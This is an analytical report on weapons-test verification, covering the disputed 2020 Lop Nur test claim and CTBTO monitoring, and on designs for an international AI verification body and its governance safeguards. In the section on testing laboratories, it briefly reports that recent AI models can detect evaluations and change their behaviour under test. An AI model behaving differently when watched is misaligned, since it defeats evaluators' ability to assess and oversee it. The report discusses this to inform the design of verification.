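On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno said China had hidden the test by decoupling, or setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock.

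The same day, Floyd said that the monitoring system had detected no event on the day in question consistent with a nuclear test explosion. The Chinese Foreign Ministry reported that China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited this statement in rejecting the charge.

On 17 February Yeaw gave the time as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude as 2.75. The signal came from a seismic station in Kazakhstan in the CTBTO's own network, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Floyd then said in another statement, published by the CTBTO (2026), that the system had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. The system can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, but these events were "far below that level", so nobody could tell from its data alone what had caused them.

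#### Why the two statements differ

Osugi finds it unclear why Floyd reported no explosion-like event and then, eleven days later, two events of unknown cause, and suggests that the secretariat may have been in touch with the US government. A more ordinary explanation is that DiNanno's speech gave only a date, while Yeaw gave the minute, which makes a faint signal much easier to find. The data center's reviewed bulletin also normally lists only events recorded by at least three of its main stations, and this one showed up only in Kazakhstan.

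The statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a tremor too small to classify is not "consistent with" a test in any useful sense. But the first was easy to read as clearing China, and China read it that way. Researchers read it similarly. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing conclusive in the images and cited Floyd's statement as further confirmation that there had been no seismic event at the site. An official in Floyd's position would do better to begin by stating what the network can't detect.

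#### What the signal shows

NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, published an analysis two days after Yeaw spoke. It found that the event's compressional waves, which push and pull rock along their path, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move rock sideways. Explosions tend to produce this pattern because they push outwards in every direction. But small earthquakes can produce the same pattern at a single station, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Yeaw was more confident, calling the event a "probable explosion" after comparing it with past explosions and earthquakes.

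NORSAR put the size at 3 to 15 tonnes, as Osugi reports. A 2012 study by the US National Academies estimated that decoupling in hard rock, like that at Lop Nur, could reduce a test's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If NORSAR's figure assumes an ordinary explosion with no cavity, a decoupled one would have had a true yield of 60 to 600 tonnes. The American account is therefore physically possible, but the same arithmetic would make any small tremor near a test site a possible nuclear test.

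The 500-tonne threshold also understates what seismologists can detect at a known site. The network might detect explosions of a few tonnes or less by comparing their signals with recordings of past explosions at the same site, according to a 2020 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report that Liang quotes. However, identifying a tremor's cause is harder than detecting it, and the tremor at Lop Nur in 2020 seems to have been detected but not identified.

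Nobody has reported radioactive gas or dust from the event. Either would be much better evidence of a nuclear test than any seismogram, but a well-contained test might have released neither. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told a meeting at the United Nations that by October 2026 nobody outside the US government had confirmed the accusations against China or Russia (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

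#### Motives

American officials had a reason to make the accusation when they did. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this order just before he described the alleged test. China called the charge a pretext for American testing. AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026) reported that Yeaw, on the day he gave the details, also said the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests. Kimball said in another speech, also titled *The CTBT at 30*, that the administration had taken no active steps toward such tests by September 2026.

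The accusation may be true even though it is convenient, and the United States may have intelligence that it won't publish. But the public evidence isn't enough to decide either way, and Floyd's later statement left the matter in roughly the same place.

In this dispute, the United States used the organization's data to reach a conclusion that the organization would not draw, and Norwegian scientists were able to examine the claim within two days. The treaty's division of labor worked in that respect. It did not settle the question, but a secretariat with the power to issue a verdict would have had the same faint signal from the same station.

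### Whether an inspection would have helped

Floyd and Kimball both argue that the treaty's unused tools could address cases like this one. If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked China to explain the event or requested an inspection.

The June 2020 case does little to show the value of inspections, though. The United States made its charge more than five years after the event. Inspectors look for gases such as xenon-133, which loses half its radioactivity about every five days, and argon-37, which does so about every five weeks. Both would have decayed away long before the charge was made. The treaty's Protocol also limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometers and 50 kilometers across. The two locations in Floyd's statement are about 59 kilometers apart, so a single inspection could not have covered both. The United States would also have had to win a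 vote in the Executive Council.

Inspections would be more useful soon after a larger event that several stations had located well. They might also deter a government from testing, because it could not be sure of removing the evidence before inspectors arrived. This is a reasonable argument for bringing the treaty into force, but it is stronger for tests that the network can already detect than for the tiny ones that governments are now arguing about.

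### Operating status and money

The monitoring network is nearly complete. The table combines the numbers in the CTBTO's annual report with the 2024 data availability figures in its background document. Data availability is the share of expected data that certified stations delivered.

| Type of station | Planned | Certified at end of 2025 | Data availability in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 88% |
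| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84% |
| Infrasound (low-frequency sound in air) | 60 | 54 | 98% |
| Hydroacoustic (sound in the oceans) | 11 | 11 | 85% |
| Radionuclide (airborne radioactivity) | 80 | 73 | 96% for particles |

Governments have spent about $3.1 billion on the organization since 1997, roughly 80 percent of it on verification. Its budget for 2026 is $139.3 million at the organization's exchange rate, the same as for 2025. Signatories used to let the budget rise with inflation, so holding it flat is a cut in real terms.

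The CTBTO had collected about 84 percent of its 2025 dues by the end of that year, down from about 94 or 95 percent in 2024, and 83 of the 187 signatories at the time had not paid in full. A signatory loses its vote if it has not paid within a year of being billed. This rule is stricter than the OPCW's or the IAEA's, but it has little effect because the CTBTO decides by consensus.

Much of the equipment is getting old. In 2025 the staff made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were at risk of failing. Signatories let the organization keep $12.4 million of a past surplus, mostly to maintain the network. The auxiliary seismic stations are a particular weakness because the treaty requires host countries to pay for their upkeep, and some poorer hosts can't afford it.

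### Ending the provisional label

Because the organization is provisional, signatories disagree about how fully to maintain its stations. Mayhew and Höfter report that some oppose full maintenance, saying the stations exist only for testing until the treaty enters into force. Others reply that the network already produces valuable data and that neglect would make it much more expensive to restore later. The second group has the better case, since the network has run for a quarter of a century and recorded six nuclear tests. Treating it as a trial mostly gives governments an excuse to pay less or to hold back data.

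Signatories could settle this by agreeing to fund the monitoring network permanently, whatever happens to the treaty. They could do so without anyone's ratification, but they would need consensus, so any government that prefers a weak network could block the agreement.

A more ambitious idea is for the 179 states that have ratified the treaty to apply it provisionally among themselves. International law allows this, and Syria provisionally applied the Chemical Weapons Convention for a month in 2013 before its membership took effect. Those states could then set up the Executive Council and inspect one another. They could not amend the 44-state rule instead, because the treaty permits amendments only after it enters into force.

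The main objection to provisional application is that it would mostly give inspectors access to countries where hardly anyone expects a test. Of the nine states that have nuclear weapons, only Britain and France have ratified the treaty, so inspectors would still have no right to visit China's test site at Lop Nur or Russia's at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. The United States, China and Russia together pay more than 40 percent of the dues and might object to financing a council on which they had no seat. The ratifying states would therefore risk losing the money and cooperation that keep the monitoring network running, and would gain little access in return. Some governments would also need their parliaments' approval.

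Lall's finding that practice matters more than formal rules fits the monitoring network quite well, since the network operates without a treaty in force. The finding does not fit inspections, because inspectors need either a legal right or an invitation to enter a suspected test site, and none has entered one in twenty-nine years of practice.

Inviting observers may be the more realistic of the two options. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran the US nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. An outsider could then check that no chain reaction had occurred, which the seismic network can't do. Campaigners had proposed similar measures in 2005, and some governments dismissed them as premature.

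In October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). The United States was also working on its own ability to detect hidden tests, and set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear blast (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Each country could learn more about the other's experiments from reciprocal visits than from the CTBTO. But other countries would have to trust what Washington and Beijing chose to say about the visits, unless the two governments also let CTBTO inspectors take part.

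## Proposals for an international AI verification body and who would govern it

No international body yet verifies anything about AI. Academics, company heads, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General began proposing one in 2023, usually as an "IAEA for AI". Most of the detailed work since then has been about how inspectors could check compliance with an agreement, with much less on who would direct them.

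### What inspectors would check

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialized chips that run for months in large data centers. The chips are expensive and few companies make them, so most proposals start by tracking them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the American think tank RAND, divides inspectors' work into two tasks. Inspectors would check that declared uses of the chips follow the rules, for example that a model passed a required safety test before its release, and they would look for undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers.

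The paper lists six verification methods: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the data passing between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. According to the paper, each could eventually verify compliance by itself, but states could probably cheat the three hardware methods until much more research is done. A body founded soon would therefore depend mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The IAEA's experience with Iran and Syria suggests that this would give the governments with the best intelligence a good deal of influence over whom the body investigated.

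Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, conclude that states could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes would put purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centers and use a shared data center, which all sides had checked, to analyze sensitive information without revealing it. This would avoid one of the OPCW's problems, because nobody would have to trust a rival's laboratory. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses whether each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses in nuclear safeguards could work for AI.

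These two works are mainly about verification methods. None of the Oxford report's three main findings concerns votes or appointments, and Krawec's analysis is technical. A council of two countries or a board of 35 could use the methods they describe, but the politics of those two bodies would be very different.

### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), has the fullest set of governance clauses. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to halt progress toward AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their treaty would ban training runs above a trillion trillion calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs above a hundredth of that limit would need permission. Owners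 would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 leading chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared facility.

A secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring. An Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China, would oversee it. The draft borrows several ideas from the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW is a useful comparison.

| Question | Draft AI agreement | OPCW |
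|---|---|---|
| How do members vote? | The United States and China decide by consensus, and each can veto the secretariat's decisions | Two-thirds of the 41-member Council, or two-thirds of those voting in the Conference of all parties |
| Who picks the head? | The Executive Council, for four years, renewable once; it can also recall the head | The Conference, for four years, renewable once; the convention has no dismissal procedure |
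| Who pays? | Members of the Executive Council | All parties |
| Who allows a challenge inspection? | Both Council members must agree | It goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Council members vote to stop it |
| Who gets the evidence? | The United States and China get everything; others get what the Council or the head chooses to share | Every party gets the final inspection report |
| Who judges compliance? | The Executive Council | The Council and the Conference |
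| Who can amend the treaty? | The Executive Council | A conference of all parties, where one negative vote defeats a proposal |

The draft models its rule for challenge inspections on one that gives the accused state no vote, but reverses it. If the United States suspected that there was a secret data center in China, an inspection would need China's consent. A finding that China had broken the agreement would seem to need it too, because the draft requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions and doesn't exclude an accused member.

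The veto matters mainly for hidden sites, because inspectors would already be monitoring the declared chips and would not need a Council vote to do so. To find hidden sites, the draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies, which would each run an independent verification effort, and it forbids the secretariat to withhold anything from them. The two governments would in effect verify each other with the secretariat's help.

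Countries other than the United States and China would be in a much weaker position. A French company planning a mid-sized training run would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. France could raise concerns, ask for an inspection and suggest amendments, but it would have no vote on the body's budget, head or rules. To leave, it would have to give a year's notice, four times what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

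The head's position is harder to judge. The treaty's power of recall would permit the kind of removal that the tribunal ruled unlawful in Bustani's case, but neither great power could use it without the other's agreement. Both would also have to agree to a second term, so a head who wanted one would have a strong reason not to offend either.

The most troubling clause would allow a party with "credible evidence" that someone was developing superintelligence to sabotage or bomb the facilities as a last resort. The party would not need a Council vote first, although the Council would review the attack afterwards. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could presumably block any finding against itself. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after those strikes, which suggests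 that bombing can undermine verification.

Scher and colleagues defend the concentration of power as realistic, arguing that no agreement would work without both countries and that a small council can change the rules quickly as AI changes. They leave open which other countries might join the Council, and they accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They argue that requiring consensus would stop either member from loosening the limits under short-term pressure. This is true, but it would also let either member block a lasting tightening of the limits. The head could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

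They also say the Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but a two-member council that decides by consensus has little in common with that board.

### An agency with control over chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building an International AI Agency more gradually, from the international AI summits and the cooperation between national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The agency would set safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies kept to them, and help spread the benefits of AI. China attended the summits but did not belong to the institutes' network, whose members were the United States, the European Union and a group of mostly allied countries.

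At first the national institutes would hold most of the evidence, because they would run the tests and share the results with their partners. Later the agency might monitor data centers remotely and send in its own auditors. In describing the agency's tasks and first four phases, Belfield doesn't give a voting rule or specify who would choose the agency's head or who would decide that a country had failed to comply.

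The last of these gaps, who would control certification, matters most because of the penalty for losing it. Belfield would back the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto action on an IAEA referral, but a country that lost its certification would lose access to these chips without any further vote. Whoever controlled certification would therefore have more power over most countries than the IAEA's Board does.

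The countries that export chips would also have to enforce the penalty. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes this point about nuclear trade, where governments, not the IAEA, control exports. The United States already restricts chip exports and could continue to do so whatever the agency concluded. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies run a joint project to build the most advanced AI. If they did that while leading the agency, they would be certifying their own project.

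Some proposals fall between a two-member council and a body open to all. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests a body that represents the whole world but gives the leading AI countries permanent seats or extra votes. This resembles the IAEA's designated Board seats and would probably cause the same disputes.

### Who could contest a finding

A team at a 2026 AI safety hackathon tried to find out how earlier agreements had divided these powers. It took 128 arms-control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database, which Uppsala University's *Research Sprint* (2026) calls one of the most comprehensive of its kind. It coded each one for access (the authority to inspect), burden (the weight of reporting and compliance) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding).

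Most agreements had no strong inspections. Agreements that allowed more access also tended to impose heavier burdens, but recourse did not keep pace with either. Bilateral agreements tended to have more inspection and heavier obligations, while multilateral ones had more consultation but weaker inspection powers. A body open to every country might therefore give most of them a chance to be heard but little other power.

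This evidence is suggestive at best. Teams at the hackathon had 48 hours to write a four-to-eight-page report, according to *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. The coding also records whether a clause exists but not whom it burdens or whether anyone uses it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks mild by this measure, although its inspections largely spare the five countries it allows to have nuclear weapons.

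The lag may also be innocent, because a state in a treaty between two equals has less need of a formal appeal. If it thinks an inspection is unfair, it can retaliate in kind or leave. Small countries in a large treaty lack that leverage. The draft by Scher and colleagues would put them in this position, since they would have heavy obligations but only Washington and Beijing could decide their complaints.

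### Doubts about the nuclear model

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect than uranium, comes largely from private companies and changes fast. Hatz answers that the comparison is still useful because it can show what won't work.

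Inspectors can count centrifuges without being able to build a bomb, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that to judge what an AI model can do, they need to be about as capable as its developers. Belfield's reply to a related objection is that training needs huge, visible equipment, which inspectors can monitor. This works for a limit on computing power but less well for a limit on a model's capabilities. To enforce a capability limit, a secretariat would have to borrow experts from the companies and countries it was inspecting. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also warns that industry might capture the regulator. Chemical and nuclear inspectors have faced this danger much less than pressure from governments.

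Enforcement is the other common worry. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, looks at Iran, Syria and Russia and concludes that verification gives governments valuable information, but that whether violators face consequences depends on the great powers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects an AI agency to depend on states' consent and to have no enforcement powers of its own. Dependence on the great powers is a bigger problem for AI than it was for Syria, because the great powers are themselves the most likely serious violators.

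Past nuclear negotiations also give some idea of which designs a rival would accept. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Hatz reports the argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. China could easily see an agency built on American chip controls as another Baruch Plan. A council of two is more like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which suited the superpowers but which countries such as India called discriminatory.

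### Whether the rivals would rather inspect each other

Since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, the two governments might not want an international body. The Cold War missile treaties left verification to the parties, and START I involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Under such an arrangement, states have no director-general to remove or majority to assemble, and each side relies on its own inspectors.

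A bilateral arrangement between the United States and China would leave out every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two stopped AI development, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so somebody would have to inspect other countries too. Those countries would also want to know that the United States and China were keeping their promises, and might not believe a joint statement from the two. An international secretariat could reassure them, but the United States and China would have to create it, and they need that reassurance least.

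Talks between the United States and China are at a much earlier stage. The two governments agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round on AI safety. The first dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials valued such talks partly for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing could reasonably suspect inspectors of seeking the same information.

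Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also share methods of testing AI models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the summit, President Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while President Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump's opposition makes an international agency unlikely while he is in office, but it doesn't rule out a bilateral arrangement.

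Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As the governments described them, neither this agreement nor the earlier steps would oblige either country to admit an inspector. The military promise would also be one of the hardest to check, since Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to verifying detailed rules on AI in weapons.

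## How an AI verification body could resist steering by powerful members

The founders of an AI verification body could write protections into its treaty that the OPCW, the IAEA and the test-ban organization lack. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left for later research how such a body would make its core decisions and how nations would share power in it. Each of the seven pressure points has a plausible remedy. A determined government can get around all of these remedies, so they would mostly make steering slower, more expensive and more public.

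### Dismissal only for cause

The treaty could let members dismiss the body's head only for a stated cause, such as serious misconduct, and only after an independent panel has heard the evidence. The nearest working precedent is the International Criminal Court (ICC), whose statute lets an absolute majority of members remove the chief prosecutor for serious misconduct or a serious breach of duty. Xinhua's *ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan removed from office over alleged sexual misconduct* (2026) reports that 82 of the 125 members voted in July 2026 to remove Khan over alleged sexual misconduct with a staff member, which he denies. NPR's *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026) reports that this was the first such removal.

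The OPCW dismissed José Bustani with the votes of 48 of its 145 members. The ICC's voting rule requires an absolute majority, which would have been 73, so it would have kept him in office even without a requirement to show cause.

Khan had sought arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and for Hamas leaders, and the United States had imposed sanctions on him. The vote also came during an American campaign to "dismantle" the court, according to AsiaOne's *ICC chief prosecutor removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations* (2026). None of this suggests that the allegations were false. But members voted by secret ballot, according to AFP's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over 'serious misconduct'* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how many voted on the evidence. The clause at least required a specific allegation that others could investigate. Nearly two years passed between the first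 allegations and the vote, whereas Bustani lost his post less than two months after the United States asked him to resign.

A government that can't dismiss the body's head can still refuse to renew the head's term. A single long term would prevent this. The ICC's prosecutor, for example, serves nine years and can't be re-elected. The treaty could also bar the head from other international posts for a few years afterwards. A similar rule at the IAEA would have ruled out Rafael Grossi's candidacy for UN secretary-general. However, a long term might leave members stuck for years with a head who is merely bad at the job. Personal sanctions like those on Khan are harder to prevent, because each government controls its own banks and borders.

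### Attribution in the treaty

Suppose inspectors find that somebody trained a model above the legal limit in a rented data center. The owner of the chips, the customer and the customer's parent company may be in three different countries. If the secretariat's only mandate in the treaty is that it "verifies compliance", members will argue over whether it may name the customer, as OPCW members have argued about Syria since 2018. A clause could instead require the secretariat to identify those responsible and state how confident it is about each party's role. Founders would need to include this clause in the original treaty, because treaties can be very hard to amend.

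The obvious way around the clause is to deny access, so that the secretariat never learns enough to name anyone. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private evaluators of AI systems report what they could not assess because information was missing, and that a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence" count as a valid result. An international secretariat could also name whoever withheld the information, since it will nearly always know who did.

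This remedy is one of the most politically difficult. It gives governments more reason to pressure the staff, and some would refuse to sign the treaty.

### Money that one member cannot cut off

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could try another agency. Kalkar and colleagues want to avoid this in AI by having a separate fund collect compulsory fees and assign the evaluators. The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto its use. Their main precedent is the American board that oversees company auditors and that companies must fund by law.

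An international body could combine assessed dues with a reserve. If a member that owes 22 percent of the dues stopped paying, a reserve equal to half a year's budget would cover the gap for a little over two years, which is longer than most governments hold a grievance over one report.

Charging members according to their AI computing power would make the body depend heavily on the United States, though it may seem fairer because inspectors would be checking that computing power. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's total, measured by the performance of its AI chip clusters, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. If it paid three-quarters of the dues and then stopped, the same reserve would last eight months. A cap on any one member's share would prevent such heavy dependence, though countries with hardly any AI would then pay more.

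A patient government can wait for any financial reserve to run out, or persuade other members to spend it on something else. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

### Several laboratories and blinded tasks

The OPCW can hide which vial came from the site, but hiding the identity of an AI model is harder because there are few leading models and an experienced evaluator would probably recognize one from its answers. The secretariat could more easily disguise smaller items, such as extracts from training records, and mix them with decoys. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests.

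Using several laboratories protects against a biased evaluator, but not against a model that behaves differently under test. Recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behavior, and even full access to their weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. An American and a Chinese laboratory could therefore both honestly reach the same wrong answer. A government could also submit a tamer version of a model than the one it uses.

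The main drawback of sending AI models to a rival's laboratory for testing is the security risk. A laboratory that receives a model's weights has the model itself, whereas a soil sample reveals very little. Governments would probably accept such testing only for material that doesn't matter much, unless the tests took place somewhere that neither side controlled.

### A register of tips

Baker and colleagues say one drawback of national intelligence is that it is harder for third parties to verify. But an AI verification body could hardly refuse tips from national intelligence agencies, because it would depend on them heavily at first.

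The secretariat could record who supplied each tip, when, about whom, and what inspectors did with it. It would keep this register secret but publish yearly totals by supplier and by target. Everyone could then see if one government had supplied nine-tenths of the tips and all of them concerned its rivals. No existing body publishes such totals, but there are partial precedents, such as the test-ban treaty's limits on what intelligence can support an inspection request. Similarly, Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing begins and log each later request for information with its reason and timing. A sudden change of plan after a tip would then be visible.

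A government could easily hide that it was the source of a tip by passing it through an ally or a newspaper, but the totals for each target country would still show whether some countries were targeted disproportionately. The drawback of the register is that some intelligence agencies would share less. It should list whistleblowers only as a category, because a leaked name could put someone in prison.

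### Publication before the vote

The treaty could require the secretariat to publish its findings a fixed time, such as two weeks, before the council votes on them. Members could still reject a finding, but they could no longer have it quietly rewritten while bargaining over votes. For example, the IAEA secretariat's report on Iran in June 2026 let outsiders see what the Board's resolution had left out.

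Publishing full reports is unrealistic for AI because they might contain trade secrets or describe how to misuse a model. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the body overseeing the evaluators, and giving the public a structured statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. An international body would also need a version in between that went to every member at the same time, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not guarantee.

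Publication would probably move the pressure to the drafting stage. The inspected state would claim that the embarrassing parts were confidential, so someone other than the state or the secretariat should rule on such claims. Inspectors should also be able to publish a dissent; the OPCW's report on Douma did not include one. Publishing an accusation also makes it harder for a government to correct the violation quietly.

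### Full powers from the first day

The IAEA started slowly, and Belfield notes that its model inspection agreement came only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. The test-ban organization still can't carry out an inspection for a different reason, which is that nine states whose ratification its treaty requires haven't ratified it. An AI treaty could avoid naming states and take effect once its members held a certain share of the world's AI computing power. The Paris climate agreement used a similar threshold, taking effect after at least 55 parties that produced at least 55 percent of emissions had joined.

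The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power and China about 15 percent, which leaves roughly 10 percent for everyone else. If the treaty took effect once countries with a set share of computing power had ratified it, any threshold above 25 percent would give the United States a veto, and any above 85 percent would give China one too. At 90 percent, the two could bring the treaty into force together and no other country could block it. This is much better than the test-ban treaty's requirement that 44 listed countries all ratify, but the treaty still couldn't take effect if either the United States or China refused.

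*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the mechanisms a multilateral treaty most needs, such as meters built into chips, would take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. The treaty could grant inspectors full legal powers at once, before the equipment is ready, and set dates for introducing each device. A reluctant member could then dispute whether a device was ready, but not whether inspectors were allowed to use it.

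### A council of fifteen

Even a well-protected secretariat sends its findings to a council. Suppose the council has 15 members, with two rival blocs of five and five unaligned states. If the secretariat reports that a member of one bloc has broken the rules, that bloc will want to defeat the finding and the other will want it to stand, so the unaligned states will decide.

The table shows how many of the five unaligned members each bloc needs. The thresholds count all 15 members, as at the OPCW Council. The last two columns give the chance that the finding stands if each unaligned member decides independently, using made-up probabilities of 70 percent for supporting a strong finding and 30 percent for supporting a weak one.

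| Rule | Needed to protect the accused | Needed to uphold the finding | Strong finding stands | Weak finding stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0 | Not enough, since the accused's bloc can block | 0% | 0% |
| Two-thirds (10 votes) | 1 | 5 | 17% | 0.2% |
| Simple majority (8 votes) | 3 | 3 | 84% | 16% |
| Reverse rule (stands unless 10 reject it) | 5 | 1 | 99.8% | 83% |

In the last three rows, the number needed to protect the accused and the number needed to uphold the finding always add up to six. Raising the number needed to protect a guilty state therefore lowers the number needed to condemn an innocent one by the same amount, so changing the threshold cannot make the council less political.

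Under the reverse rule, though, the accusing bloc can't act until the secretariat makes a finding. The rule moves the decision from the council to the staff, which is an improvement only if the staff are more reliable. If a powerful member had captured the secretariat, the rule would protect fabricated findings too, as the 83 percent suggests. Founders should adopt it only together with the protections for the head, the laboratories and publication.

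The reverse rule also means that governments that abstain to avoid taking sides would no longer help the accused by default. In most recent votes on Iran, between 8 and 12 of the IAEA Board's 35 members have abstained. If two unaligned members of the imaginary council supported the finding and three abstained, the finding would have seven votes and would fail under both the simple-majority and two-thirds rules. It would stand under the reverse rule because only five members had rejected it.

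The OPCW uses a reverse rule for challenge inspections, under which an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a stronger version for trade disputes. Under the arrangement the WTO replaced in 1995, the losing government could block a ruling. Under WTO rules, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. But the United States has refused to approve new appeal judges, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear a case. A losing government can therefore keep a ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that can't be heard. An AI treaty could guard against this by keeping officials in their posts until members agree on successors.

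A reasonable compromise would be to let findings of fact stand unless ten members reject them, but to require ten votes for any penalty. A bloc would then need broad support to overturn a finding or to impose a penalty.

### What is different about AI

#### Companies hold the evidence

Private companies own most of what inspectors would want, such as model weights, training records and chip logs. Kalkar and colleagues write that the developers of the most advanced models largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing and what becomes public. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access, but there are already tensions over what the evaluators may publish.

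A powerful member can use its companies to obstruct inspectors while denying responsibility. The government can say that it is cooperating fully while its leading company cites trade secrets. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry cited trade secrets when it lobbied against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons. An AI treaty should count a company's refusal as its government's refusal. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a step in this direction by requiring members to pass laws that bind their industries.

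#### Few evaluators live outside the leading states

Kalkar and colleagues warn that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies they evaluate, and that shared networks and ideas could weaken scrutiny. Evaluators are also likely to be scarce in countries that lack the hardware to train them on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips used for advanced AI.

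A secretariat that hired only on skill would probably be full of Americans, Chinese and people from a few allied countries, many of them former employees of the companies under inspection. Barring people who own shares in those companies would help with financial conflicts of interest, but not with national loyalty. Training inspectors from other countries would help more, though it would take years.

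#### The rules go out of date

A limit on computing power becomes outdated quickly, unlike a ban on sarin, whose chemistry doesn't change. Training runs at the frontier have doubled in size about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a limit set at today's frontier would be a quarter of the size of frontier runs in a year if the trend continued. Developers can also get similar abilities from less computing power by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is a reason to lower the limit.

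Somebody therefore has to keep revising the rules, and each revision gives governments a chance to steer. A government could ask for a limit just above what its own companies plan to build and just below its rival's next model. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China a veto over lasting changes. A treaty could instead let the secretariat publish a proposed change with its reasons, and apply the reverse rule to it. This would be faster and harder for one bloc to stop, but it would give unelected officials a lot of power over a huge industry.

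#### Checks that both sides can confirm

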